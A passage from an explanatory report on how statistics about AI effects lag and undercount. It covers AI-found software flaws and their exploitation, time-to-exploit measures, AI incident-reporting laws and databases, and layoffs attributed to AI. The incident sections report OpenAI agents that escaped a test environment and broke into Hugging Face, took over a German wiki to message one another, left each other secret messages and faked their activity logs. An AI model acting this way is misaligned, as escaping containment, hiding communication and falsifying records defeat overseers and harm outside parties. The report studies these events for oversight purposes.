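Duplicates are a weaker part of the case. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. Garrity took the ledger's increase from two duplicates in September to 1,654 in November as proof that other people were finding the flaws first, but this definition doesn't support that reading. Bugs that were already known are listed as "withdrawn", and these rose from 245 to 419. The duplicates do show that the candidate count is inflated,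 since they make up 23% of the ledger. They also forced Anthropic to lower its count of unreviewed reports sent to maintainers, from nearly 5,000 in October to 3,225 in November. The drop is about the size of the new duplicates, which Anthropic had stopped counting.

The curl project's experience is the hardest for Anthropic to explain away. The project received 45 reports and had begun to publish its assessments of 34. It had decided that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and not yet ruled on nine. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the same figures and says Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment. Garrity thinks the figures cast doubt on the 94% confirmation rate. They don't test it directly, because OSS Scanner's reports skip the review that produces that rate, and because the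 firms check whether a bug is real, while curl decides whether it is a security flaw by its own rules.

The two rates give a rough range for the number of real flaws among the 37,966 candidates. At 94%, there would be about 35,800 before removing duplicates. At 24%, the rate in curl's 25 decided cases, there would be about 9,100. Neither sample is representative, since Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious and curl is a single project. All the real flaws in the curl sample were minor.

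The low CVE count is thus weak evidence about what the models can find. Candidates have to pass reviewers, maintainers and a disclosure window before they can become CVEs, and most had not passed review. VulnCheck's count also grew from 126 in July to 442 in November. Results came faster where a maintainer had staff ready. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 took two weeks to find the 22 Firefox flaws mentioned earlier. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to nearly a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in all of 2025. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, the best models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

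The low counts are good evidence of how many flaws were fixed. Seven months after the launch, Glasswing's open-source work had led to several hundred known repairs, far fewer than anyone would have forecast from Anthropic's spring announcements.

### How many flaws attackers use

Flaws do harm when they are exploited, but counts of exploited flaws vary by catalogue. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 239 in the company's own catalogue and 82 in CISA's. VulnCheck had 495. Greig reported that Google, using a different method, counted 141 between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about 18 a month, up from 11.

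Google's count covers flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period, so a shorter period should lower the monthly rate. The two-thirds rise in that rate is therefore probably not a result of comparing eight months of 2026 with all of 2025. However, the number of published flaws also grew. Google's count equals 0.27% of Epoch AI's CVE total for 2025 and 0.25% of its total for the first eight months of 2026.

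VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months and published CVEs by 45%, so the ratio of newly exploited flaws to published CVEs fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) is typical of the press coverage, though it does mention that evidence of exploitation often comes late.

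A flaw can enter a KEV catalogue long after it is disclosed, because attackers may not use it until then, and someone must notice the attack, work out which flaw was used and report it. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its catalogue in 2025, and only 47.7% of them had 2025 CVE identifiers (VulnCheck, 2026). The next table groups VulnCheck's entries by the time between the CVE record and the first evidence of exploitation.

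| Time after CVE publication | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The 1.4% is the number of exploited flaws of all ages divided by the number of new flaws, so it is not the share of this year's flaws that attackers have used. About 200 of the roughly 34,900 CVEs published in the first half of 2026, or about 0.6%, had evidence of exploitation within 31 days.

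That share will probably rise. In 2025, 38% of newly exploited flaws had evidence of exploitation by the end of their first month. If the flaws of early 2026 follow the same pattern, the 200 should grow to about 530 (200 / 0.38), and the share to about 1.5%. This is the chain ladder again, and it fails if the pattern changes because attackers speed up or lose interest. The 2025 pattern may also make late exploitation look rarer than it is, because fewer flaws came out in earlier years, leaving fewer old ones to attack.

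The similar exploitation rates for AI-found flaws (1.3%) and all flaws (1.4%) are also less reassuring than they look. Most large AI searches began in spring 2026, so many of the 1,061 AI-found flaws were only weeks or months old, while the 1.4% includes attacks on flaws from years ago. The AI-found flaws may have been exploited more often than other flaws of the same age, possibly because they include flaws in Windows and Linux, which attackers always care about. With only 14 exploited flaws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Anthropic's figure of two exploited flaws out of 442 is even less useful for forecasting.

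Network defenders have to deal with every exploited flaw, whatever share of all flaws those make up. When a vendor finds and quietly fixes a flaw, that share falls without causing anyone trouble. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and Google's analysts think AI may be making this easier. In February CISA warned of a flaw in BeyondTrust, a remote-access product, that an AI agent built by the company Hacktron had found. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven.

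The coverage of exploited-flaw catalogues also changes over time. A third of VulnCheck's entries for the first half of 2026 concern content management systems, the software behind many websites. VulnCheck links the rise in exploited CVEs since 2024 to firms that began assigning CVE identifiers to WordPress add-ons in large numbers. Attackers may already have been exploiting such flaws before then.

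### Has the time to exploit collapsed?

Time to exploit is the gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known use in an attack. Zero Day Clock, a website whose call to action many well-known security experts have signed, tracks it for about 3,500 exploited flaws. Its *Methodology* gives these results as of 11 May 2026, grouped by the year in each flaw's CVE identifier. The mean leaves out the highest and lowest 5% of values.

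| Year of CVE | Exploited by the day of disclosure | Mean, days | Median, days | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 19% | 830 | 771 | 273 |
| 2020 | 23% | 487 | 231 | 359 |
| 2022 | 34% | 263 | 68 | 450 |
| 2024 | 48% | 53 | 0.5 | 620 |
| 2025 | 54% | 21 | 0 | 483 |
| 2026 | 68% | 2.4 | 0 | 44 |

By August, the mean time to exploit for 2026 had reached −23 hours, according to Gerlach (2026) in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, a post on the security company StackHawk's blog. The negative value means that, on average, attacks came before disclosure.

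Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, also reported that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023. Gerlach cites Google's finding that attackers exploited 12% of already-disclosed flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Those must be percentages of the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, since attackers exploit only 1–2% of all published flaws.

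Any list of exploited flaws undercounts recent ones that take a long time to be exploited. Attackers have had eight years to exploit flaws from 2018, but they had had at most four months to exploit those from 2026 when Zero Day Clock made its table. The table therefore could not include a 2026 flaw that took 200 days to be exploited.

Gerlach raised this problem himself and dismissed it. Truncation, he wrote, could pull the average towards zero, but "It cannot manufacture a negative one." A small example shows why this is wrong. Suppose attackers eventually use ten of a year's flaws, four of them 10 days before disclosure and six of them 400 days after. The true mean is

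(4 × −10 + 6 × 400) / 10 = 236 days

Three months after disclosure, only the first four are visible. This truncation lowers the mean from 236 days to −10 and the median from 400 days to −10. Trimming the extremes doesn't help, because all the visible values are the same.

Gerlach is right that truncation cannot create false pre-disclosure attacks, and the four early attacks in the example did happen. But such attacks already made up 19% of the 2018 group, and a young group consists mostly of them until the slower attacks arrive. His prediction that the sign would not change was also shaky, because the figure had gone from +2.4 days in May to −23 hours in August.

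VulnCheck's data can be used to check Zero Day Clock's figures, because both draw on the same catalogue. VulnCheck groups flaws by when the evidence of exploitation appeared, so its newest period includes flaws exploited long after publication. VulnCheck's share of flaws exploited by the day of publication was 23.6% in 2024, according to its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), then 29% in 2025 and 23% in the first half of 2026. Zero Day Clock's share rose from 48% to 68% over the same years. Most of that rise probably comes from Zero Day Clock grouping flaws by the year of the CVE.

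Brian Martin, who blogs as Jericho and wrote *VDB Woes*, criticised Zero Day Clock's dates in *Zero Day Clock – All The Pieces Matter*. Few people recorded exploitation systematically in 2018. CISA's catalogue opened in late 2021 and gives only the date when CISA added a flaw, so a flaw disclosed in mid-2018 can't have a CISA date less than three years later, even if attackers used it in its first week. Zero Day Clock uses earlier dates from other sources where it can, but many of its early gaps between disclosure and exploitation are probably too long. Its recent gaps are too short because flaws that will be exploited later aren't counted yet. Both errors make the fall in the gap look steeper.

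Martin's other main objection is that the date of a CVE record is often not the date of disclosure. The Ruby flaw mentioned earlier had no public CVE information more than a month after the project announced it. If disclosure were dated by the CVE record, an attack two weeks after the announcement would count as an attack *before* disclosure. Zero Day Clock partly concedes this in an earlier description of its method, which lists late publication and catalogues that record only the day as possible causes of spurious negative values. For 2024, Martin found 320 attacks before disclosure in the site's data and 89 in VulnDB, the commercial database he works on. He has a competing product to defend and admits that he can't prove his case without the site's raw data, but a difference that large is hard to explain by rivalry.

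A better measure follows every flaw for the same length of time, say 31 days. The analyst takes all flaws published at least 31 days ago and counts how many attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. Flaws from 2024 and 2026 are then comparable, because later attacks are left out for both. VulnCheck's table allows a rough version of this measure. The share of published CVEs exploited by day 31 fell from 0.70% in 2025 to 0.55% in the first half of 2026, but the share exploited between day 1 and day 31 rose from 0.17% to 0.21%. The number exploited between day 1 and day 31 went from 80 in a year to 75 in six months, so the pace nearly doubled. This increase is the best evidence in VulnCheck's data that attackers are getting faster, and it fits Google's account of attackers who study patches, though it is much less dramatic than a collapse to below zero.

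A fixed one-year window gives no result until a year has passed. Survival analysis can use incomplete histories, as medical researchers do when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It includes the flaws that nobody has attacked yet, and estimates the risk at each age from all the flaws that have reached that age.

Suppose 1,000 flaws are a year old and another 2,000 are three months old. In their first three months attackers used 4 of the older group and 8 of the newer, which is 12 in 3,000, or 0.4%. Between the fourth month and the twelfth they used 6 of the 996 older flaws that remained, or 0.6%. The estimated share exploited within a year is

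1 − (1 − 0.004) × (1 − 0.006) ≈ 1.0%

Dividing the 18 exploited flaws by all 3,000 would give 0.6%. The estimate for the later months comes entirely from the older group, so it assumes that the newer flaws will face the same risk at the same age. If AI tools are changing how quickly attackers exploit old flaws, that part of the estimate will reflect the change last.

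## Incident filings and incident databases

Attackers leave traces that many outsiders can see, so several firms can keep competing lists of exploited flaws. But when an AI system injures a patient or escapes a test environment, the company that runs it may hold all the evidence. Several governments therefore require companies to report such events. Carmakers and medical device makers have had to do so for years. The laws aimed at the most powerful AI models are newer, and by late 2026 the public knew of hardly any filings under them.

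### What companies must report, and what the public sees

Each law sets a deadline for companies to report an incident to the government, but the public may learn of it a year later, or never.

| System | Who files | Trigger | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
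| New York, RAISE Act | Large AI developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Nothing yet, since the law starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply the systems | A serious incident linked to the system | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | No individual reports |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Companies that supply the models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Whatever the company or the European Commission confirms |
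| US crash reports for automated driving | Carmakers and robotaxi operators | Certain crashes with the system in use | Five days for serious crashes | A spreadsheet, usually updated monthly |
| US medical-device reports | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | 30 days for most manufacturer reports | A searchable database |
| US securities filings | Listed companies | A cyberattack that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgement | The filing itself, at once |

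California's law took effect in January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
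- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

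Only deception can qualify as an incident without harm to anyone. The 15-day deadline runs from the day the company discovers the incident, so there is no deadline for an incident it never notices. An analysis by the California Assembly describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself, which would be much stricter.

The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal, which also accepts reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Nobody can obtain them through a public records request. The state may share them with legislators and the governor, but those copies may be redacted to protect trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

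The public will get a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists 1 January 2027 as the first due date and no filing so far. If a company discovered an incident on 12 January 2026 and reported it on time, by 27 January, the public would wait another eleven months for a summary that need not identify the company.

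The summary covers incidents that the Office has reviewed since its last report, so a filing not yet reviewed would have to wait for the next summary. The Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The total will therefore depend partly on staff time, as does the NVD's count of enriched flaws.

New York's RAISE Act has a shorter reporting deadline than California's law, and the 2025 bill also defined reportable incidents more broadly. It covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and a spokesman for its author told the San Francisco Public Press that these could include events that had not yet led to harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. A forecast of New York's first filings depends heavily on which definition the final law uses, because the broader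 one would cover many near misses.

### The European Union's two reporting duties

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or built into regulated products. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a supplier must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes a likely causal link between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone dies, and two days for widespread breaches of the law or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The supplier may file an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

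In September 2025 the European Commission published a draft template for reporting serious AI incidents and said the duty to report them would apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A forecaster who relied on that date would have expected the first reports this autumn. But an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duty was due to start. It delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The rules for listed uses now start in December 2027, and Article 73 probably covers few or no systems before then.

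The amendment will also divide incident reports between the EU's AI Office and national authorities. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The AI Office then passes the information on to a national authority, so anyone who adds up the two sets of figures could count the same incident twice.

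A separate duty in Article 55 already applies to the most powerful general-purpose models. OpenAI has filed a report about an incident in spring 2026, when its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took over a dormant German-language wiki. The agents used it for two months to pass messages to one another and made about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September.

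The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the reporting lag or tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It is unclear which deadline would apply to agents that behaved in unintended ways but did no measurable damage.

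### Crash reports, medical devices and securities filings

Older reporting systems have been running long enough for their faults to be visible. In June 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Its first summary, a year later, listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance over about ten months, 273 of them reported by Tesla.

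NHTSA warned against using these figures to rank companies. Companies have to report only the crashes they know about. Teslas send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while other carmakers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. A carmaker whose vehicles send back no data could therefore file almost nothing without breaking the rules. The figures also didn't show how many miles each company's customers had driven with the system on.

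Even Tesla's count was incomplete. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot system in April 2024, it noted that the company mostly received data on crashes that set off an air bag or a similar device. Air bags go off in only 18% of crashes that the police record. Many of the other crashes are too minor to qualify for reporting, so Tesla's reporting rate may be higher than 18%, but some do qualify, such as when a car hits a pedestrian.

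In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla crash reports that had arrived months after the crashes, although the rules required them within one or five days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. A nowcast based on earlier reporting delays would have missed those crashes.

Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car was towed away. The number of reported crashes may therefore fall after that date even if driving is no safer.

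A company can also file on time and leave out the most important fact. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. The company paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024, and later that year admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The crash was counted from the start, but the first reports understated its severity.

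In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that fewer than 1% of medical-device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The estimate shows how little a voluntary system can collect, but it is no guide to today's reporting rate because Congress has since required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries.

In a 2025 *BMJ* study, Alexander Everhart and colleagues measured how late manufacturers' reports were, using about 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. About 71% arrived within the 30-day limit, 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% took longer than 180 days. The rest had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

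About two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event, so a delay distribution cut off at six months would miss most of them. The study included only reports that arrived, so it does not measure how many never did.

The public database has at times been missing far more. For about two decades the FDA let some manufacturers report certain known problems in summaries that it left out of the database. Kaiser Health News, an American health news service, revealed in 2019 that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. The FDA ended the programme and released reports on about 5.7 million incidents, some of them 20 years old.

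Reports about AI are hard to identify because the form doesn't reliably show whether an algorithm contributed. In a 2024 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 (25%), while 148 (35%) did not contain enough information to tell. The share with a possible AI contribution could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%. A keyword search would not give a more certain count.

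Securities filings have the shortest gap between filing and publication, because investors see them at once. The delay comes before filing. For example, Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that state-linked hackers had broken into its email systems. It had detected them a week earlier, but the break-in dated from late November 2023.

The coverage of these filings also changed within months of the rule's start in December 2023. Some companies, including Microsoft, had used the new category for attacks they had not judged to be material. In May 2024 a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked companies to file such reports under a different heading. Many did, so the number of filings in the original category fell even though the companies were still disclosing attacks. Companies also don't have to say whether the attackers used AI.

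### Databases built from news reports

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draw on published reports, so they don't depend on company filings. Anyone can submit published reports of harm or near harm from an AI system to the AI Incident Database, which is a non-profit project. Its editors decide whether a submission describes a new incident and group reports of the same event under one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to find and classify news stories.

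The editors' work adds a further delay. Stanford University's *AI Index*, an annual report, used the database to count 123 incidents in 2023. The next edition counted 233 in 2024 and described this as a rise of 56.4%, which implies about 149 for 2023. Editors had probably added about 26 more 2023 incidents in the meantime.

The 56.4% rise therefore has the same fault as comparing unequal rows in the reporting triangle. Comparing the first published count for each year gives a rise of 89%, but this comparison is fairer only if the editors worked at about the same speed in both years.

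The OECD's software adds entries without an editor's review. It recorded several hundred incidents and hazards a month in 2025, while the AI Incident Database has recorded a few hundred incidents a year. Much of the difference arises because the OECD counts hazards, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. If the OECD changed its software or its list of news sources, the whole series could suddenly change.

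Incident counts also depend on what a database treats as one incident. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a case in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites in 53 instances. A database that counted each instance would have 53 entries for the same case. Both methods are defensible, but they could lead to very different answers to a forecasting question about the number of AI incidents.

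Both collections depend on someone writing about the event. Avanzi and colleagues identify this as a problem in databases of cyberattacks, some of which draw on news stories. They say new reporting laws, more media attention, and more sources for the compilers to search can each raise the count without any change in the attacks. They think such differences in data collection may help explain why studies of how often data breaches occur reach contradictory conclusions. All three changes have also affected the recording of AI incidents since 2023.

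A small example shows how strong the effect of media attention can be. Suppose that 1,000 minor AI incidents happen every year and that 20 news outlets cover the subject. Each outlet has a 1% chance of reporting any one incident, independently of the others. The chance that at least one outlet reports an incident is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

The database therefore records about 182 incidents. If another 20 outlets hire an AI reporter, the chance that an incident is recorded rises to 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%, and the database records 331. The count rises by 82% although the number of incidents is the same.

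A count limited to deaths is less sensitive to media attention than the total count. If each outlet has a 50% chance of covering an incident in which someone dies, the incident will almost certainly appear in the database whether there are 20 outlets or 40. This depends on people realising that AI played a part, as Hugging Face did at once when an AI agent attacked it in July 2026, although it didn't know whose agent it was.

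### One event in many registers

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of their hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from the editors' notes in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* and from the companies' statements.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
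|---|---|
| Early July | The agents gain access to the internet |
| 11 July | The database's inferred date for the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models did it |
| 28 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline, and OpenAI reports that its models also used accounts on four other services |
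| 10 August | California officials discuss the case at a legislative hearing |
| Late August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish their findings |
| 25 September | Independent researchers publish a reconstruction |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said only that the attackers had moved through its systems "over a weekend". The database's editors chose the Saturday as the date. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had still given an exact date. The answer to whether such an attack would happen by 10 July might therefore have depended on an editor's inference.

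The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the breach took five days to become public and that the responsible company came forward five days after that. Someone counting cyberattacks could have added it on 16 July, but someone counting accidents at AI companies had no reason to add it until OpenAI (2026) published its statement on 21 July.

The earlier events took longer to become public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) appeared on 26 August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May but limited the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Even the most detailed public account therefore starts on a date OpenAI chose. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem.

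The event left very different traces in different records.

| Record | What it holds on the July event |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | One entry, with 12 press and company reports |
| OECD monitor | Almost certainly news stories, given the worldwide coverage |
| California's SB 53 reports | State officials said the event was below the threshold |
| EU reports on general-purpose models | No known report, because the one that the Commission confirmed concerns the German wiki |
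| CVE list | Flaws in the software that the agents broke through |
| US securities filings | Nothing from Hugging Face, a private company |
| Police records | Hugging Face's complaint, which is not public |

The CVE entries are easy to misread. Willison (2026), a software developer and widely read blogger, noted that JFrog, the maker of the software, credited OpenAI with eight CVEs in a single release. OpenAI explained that its models had found some of the flaws during its later review, so the eight are not a list of what the agents used. A count of CVEs also wouldn't show that some of them were connected to a real break-in.

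OpenAI might argue that the EU duty did not apply, because Article 55 applies only to models that a company has placed on the market, and OpenAI described the model chiefly responsible as an internal research prototype. But OpenAI also named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did not describe as a prototype, so the argument may not cover everything that happened.

The California decision was also less clear-cut than it sounds. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributed it to the law covering only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. But under the law's text, deception can qualify without any harm, and the exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, while OpenAI's test measured hacking ability.

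Mission Local reported that the outside investigators found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Whether that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgement. About two weeks before those findings came out, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold". The Office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

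Other companies soon disclosed similar events. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reported several cases in which its models had compromised outside systems during tests. Meta also disclosed one. A chart of these events by publication date would show a burst in late July and August, but the companies were partly reporting what they found when they checked older tests, so the burst reflects when they looked more than when their models began to misbehave.

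### What a zero means

California's first summary, in January 2027, may show no critical safety incidents. Readers could not tell from that number alone whether no incidents happened, some happened but fell below the threshold, or companies did not report those that qualified.

The events of summer 2026 show that serious incidents can occur even when the count is low. None of the disclosed breakouts triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A count of zero would therefore be weak evidence that AI companies had kept their models under control, even if every company had followed the law.

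Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She also said no company had reached the law's thresholds when it passed. If so, outsiders could not tell a company with nothing to report from one that ignored the law.

In late July KQED listed Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI among the developers that had not disclosed a similar event, and warned that this did not mean they had had none. Meta announced one within days. A count of zero for Meta would have matched public disclosures in late July but been wrong about what had happened.

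If qualifying incidents happen independently at an average rate of three a year, the chance of a year without any is about 5% (e^−3). A year with no reports is therefore good evidence that the rate is below three, provided companies report every incident. If they report only one in five, a year with no reports is good evidence only that the rate is below about 15, and if the share they report is unknown, this limit can't be calculated.

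A count of zero is more informative when a similar system has already produced reports. NHTSA received hundreds of crash reports in its order's first year, so a month with none would suggest a fault in the reporting. California has no such history, and its threshold is so high that zero was always the most likely count. A forecaster asked whether the first summary will include at least one incident should think mainly about how companies and officials will interpret the deception clause, because it is the only reporting criterion that doesn't require someone to be harmed.

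The threshold may change before there are enough summaries to compare. OpenAI, which opposed California's earlier and stricter bill, now wants lawmakers to strengthen SB 53. If they lower the threshold in 2027, the next summary could list several incidents after a first one that listed none, even if the models' behavior had not changed.

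## Jobs, layoffs and productivity statistics

Since March 2025, New York's Department of Labor has asked every employer that files a layoff notice whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the cuts. A little over a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had answered yes, according to the National Law Review. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 3 December 2026) also reports zero, but its phrase "in the year since" suggests that this is the same one-year count.

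The question is a required checkbox on the state's version of the WARN notice, which employers must send 90 days before a mass layoff. The lawyers Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain that an employer who ticks the box must then select the technology, such as AI or robots.

Companies cite AI as a reason for layoffs much more freely in public announcements. Two Goldman Sachs economists, Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts and the reasons employers give.

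| Record | Period | Job cuts attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York notices | March 2025 to about spring 2026 | None, from more than 160 companies |
| Goldman Sachs | May 2023 to October 2026 | 208,000 |
| Challenger | 2023 to November 2026 | 214,218 |
| Challenger | January to November 2025 | 54,694 (5% of all cuts) |
| Challenger | January to November 2026 | 142,393 (21% of all cuts) |

Challenger's total up to October was about 193,000, so the two private counts differ by only 8%. But both rely on what companies announce, so they are not independent evidence.

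Chance alone is unlikely to explain why none of the 160 companies in New York's data reported cutting jobs because of AI. If one company in twenty had made such cuts and reported them honestly, the probability of finding none among 160 would be 0.95^160, or about 1 in 3,700. But Challenger's 5% is a share of jobs, and a few large technology companies may account for most of those jobs. If fewer than one company in fifty made such cuts, finding none among 160 could be due to chance.

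### Too little credit and too much

An employer who ticks New York's box tells a government department that its layoffs are tied to AI. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells layoff software, told Bloomberg that naming AI carries "real reputational risk", as quoted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Leaving the box empty is also easy to defend. Suppose a software firm loses a big customer and dismisses a tenth of its programmers, and the rest can cope because AI writes much of their code. Its lawyers could honestly say that the lost customer caused the layoffs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

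Lichtenberg points out that Goldman's count of announced layoffs also leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that a company never advertises and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's model put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in June 2026. The 208,000 announced layoffs average about 5,000 a month over the whole period, but Challenger's figures for January to October 2026 average about 12,100. Challenger's average is close to the model's estimate, but this may be a coincidence, since the model estimates a net change in employment and Challenger adds up gross cuts.

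Employers can also overstate AI's role in layoffs. Investors would rather hear that a company is reorganising around AI than that it hired too many people, and commentators call this use of AI as an excuse "AI washing". A company can also mislead while telling the truth. Andy Challenger said in April that whether or not individual jobs were being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is", meaning that companies were cutting staff to pay for AI. A firm that dismisses 500 people to help pay for computing power can fairly name AI as the reason, even if no software does any of their work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) raises the same doubt, reporting that employers keep citing AI but the labour data do not support them.

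Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but said the cuts were meant to reduce bureaucracy, according to Fortune (2026). Another company might have blamed AI for similar cuts, which would have added 16,000 to the count of layoffs attributed to AI.

The monthly count varies widely because single announcements are so large. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, about 40% of that month's total, and for only 1,265 in October. The November figure was 20,992, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. Lichtenberg wrote on 4 December that the layoff count had "gone flat". That fairly described the October data, but Challenger had published November's figures on 3 December.

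Much of November's jump may come from one company. Consumer-goods makers announced 16,807 cuts that month, the most since at least 2012 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*), and Procter & Gamble had just said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. If Challenger counted that plan under AI, as seems likely, November's figure includes jobs that will disappear over the next four years, and some that may never disappear if the company changes its plans. Such cuts are recorded before they happen, so their reporting lag is negative.

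A recession would disturb the series again. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Employers could then attribute those layoffs to "market and economic conditions", a category Challenger already uses and the most common reason in 2026. The number of cuts attributed to AI could therefore fall even as AI displaced more workers than ever.

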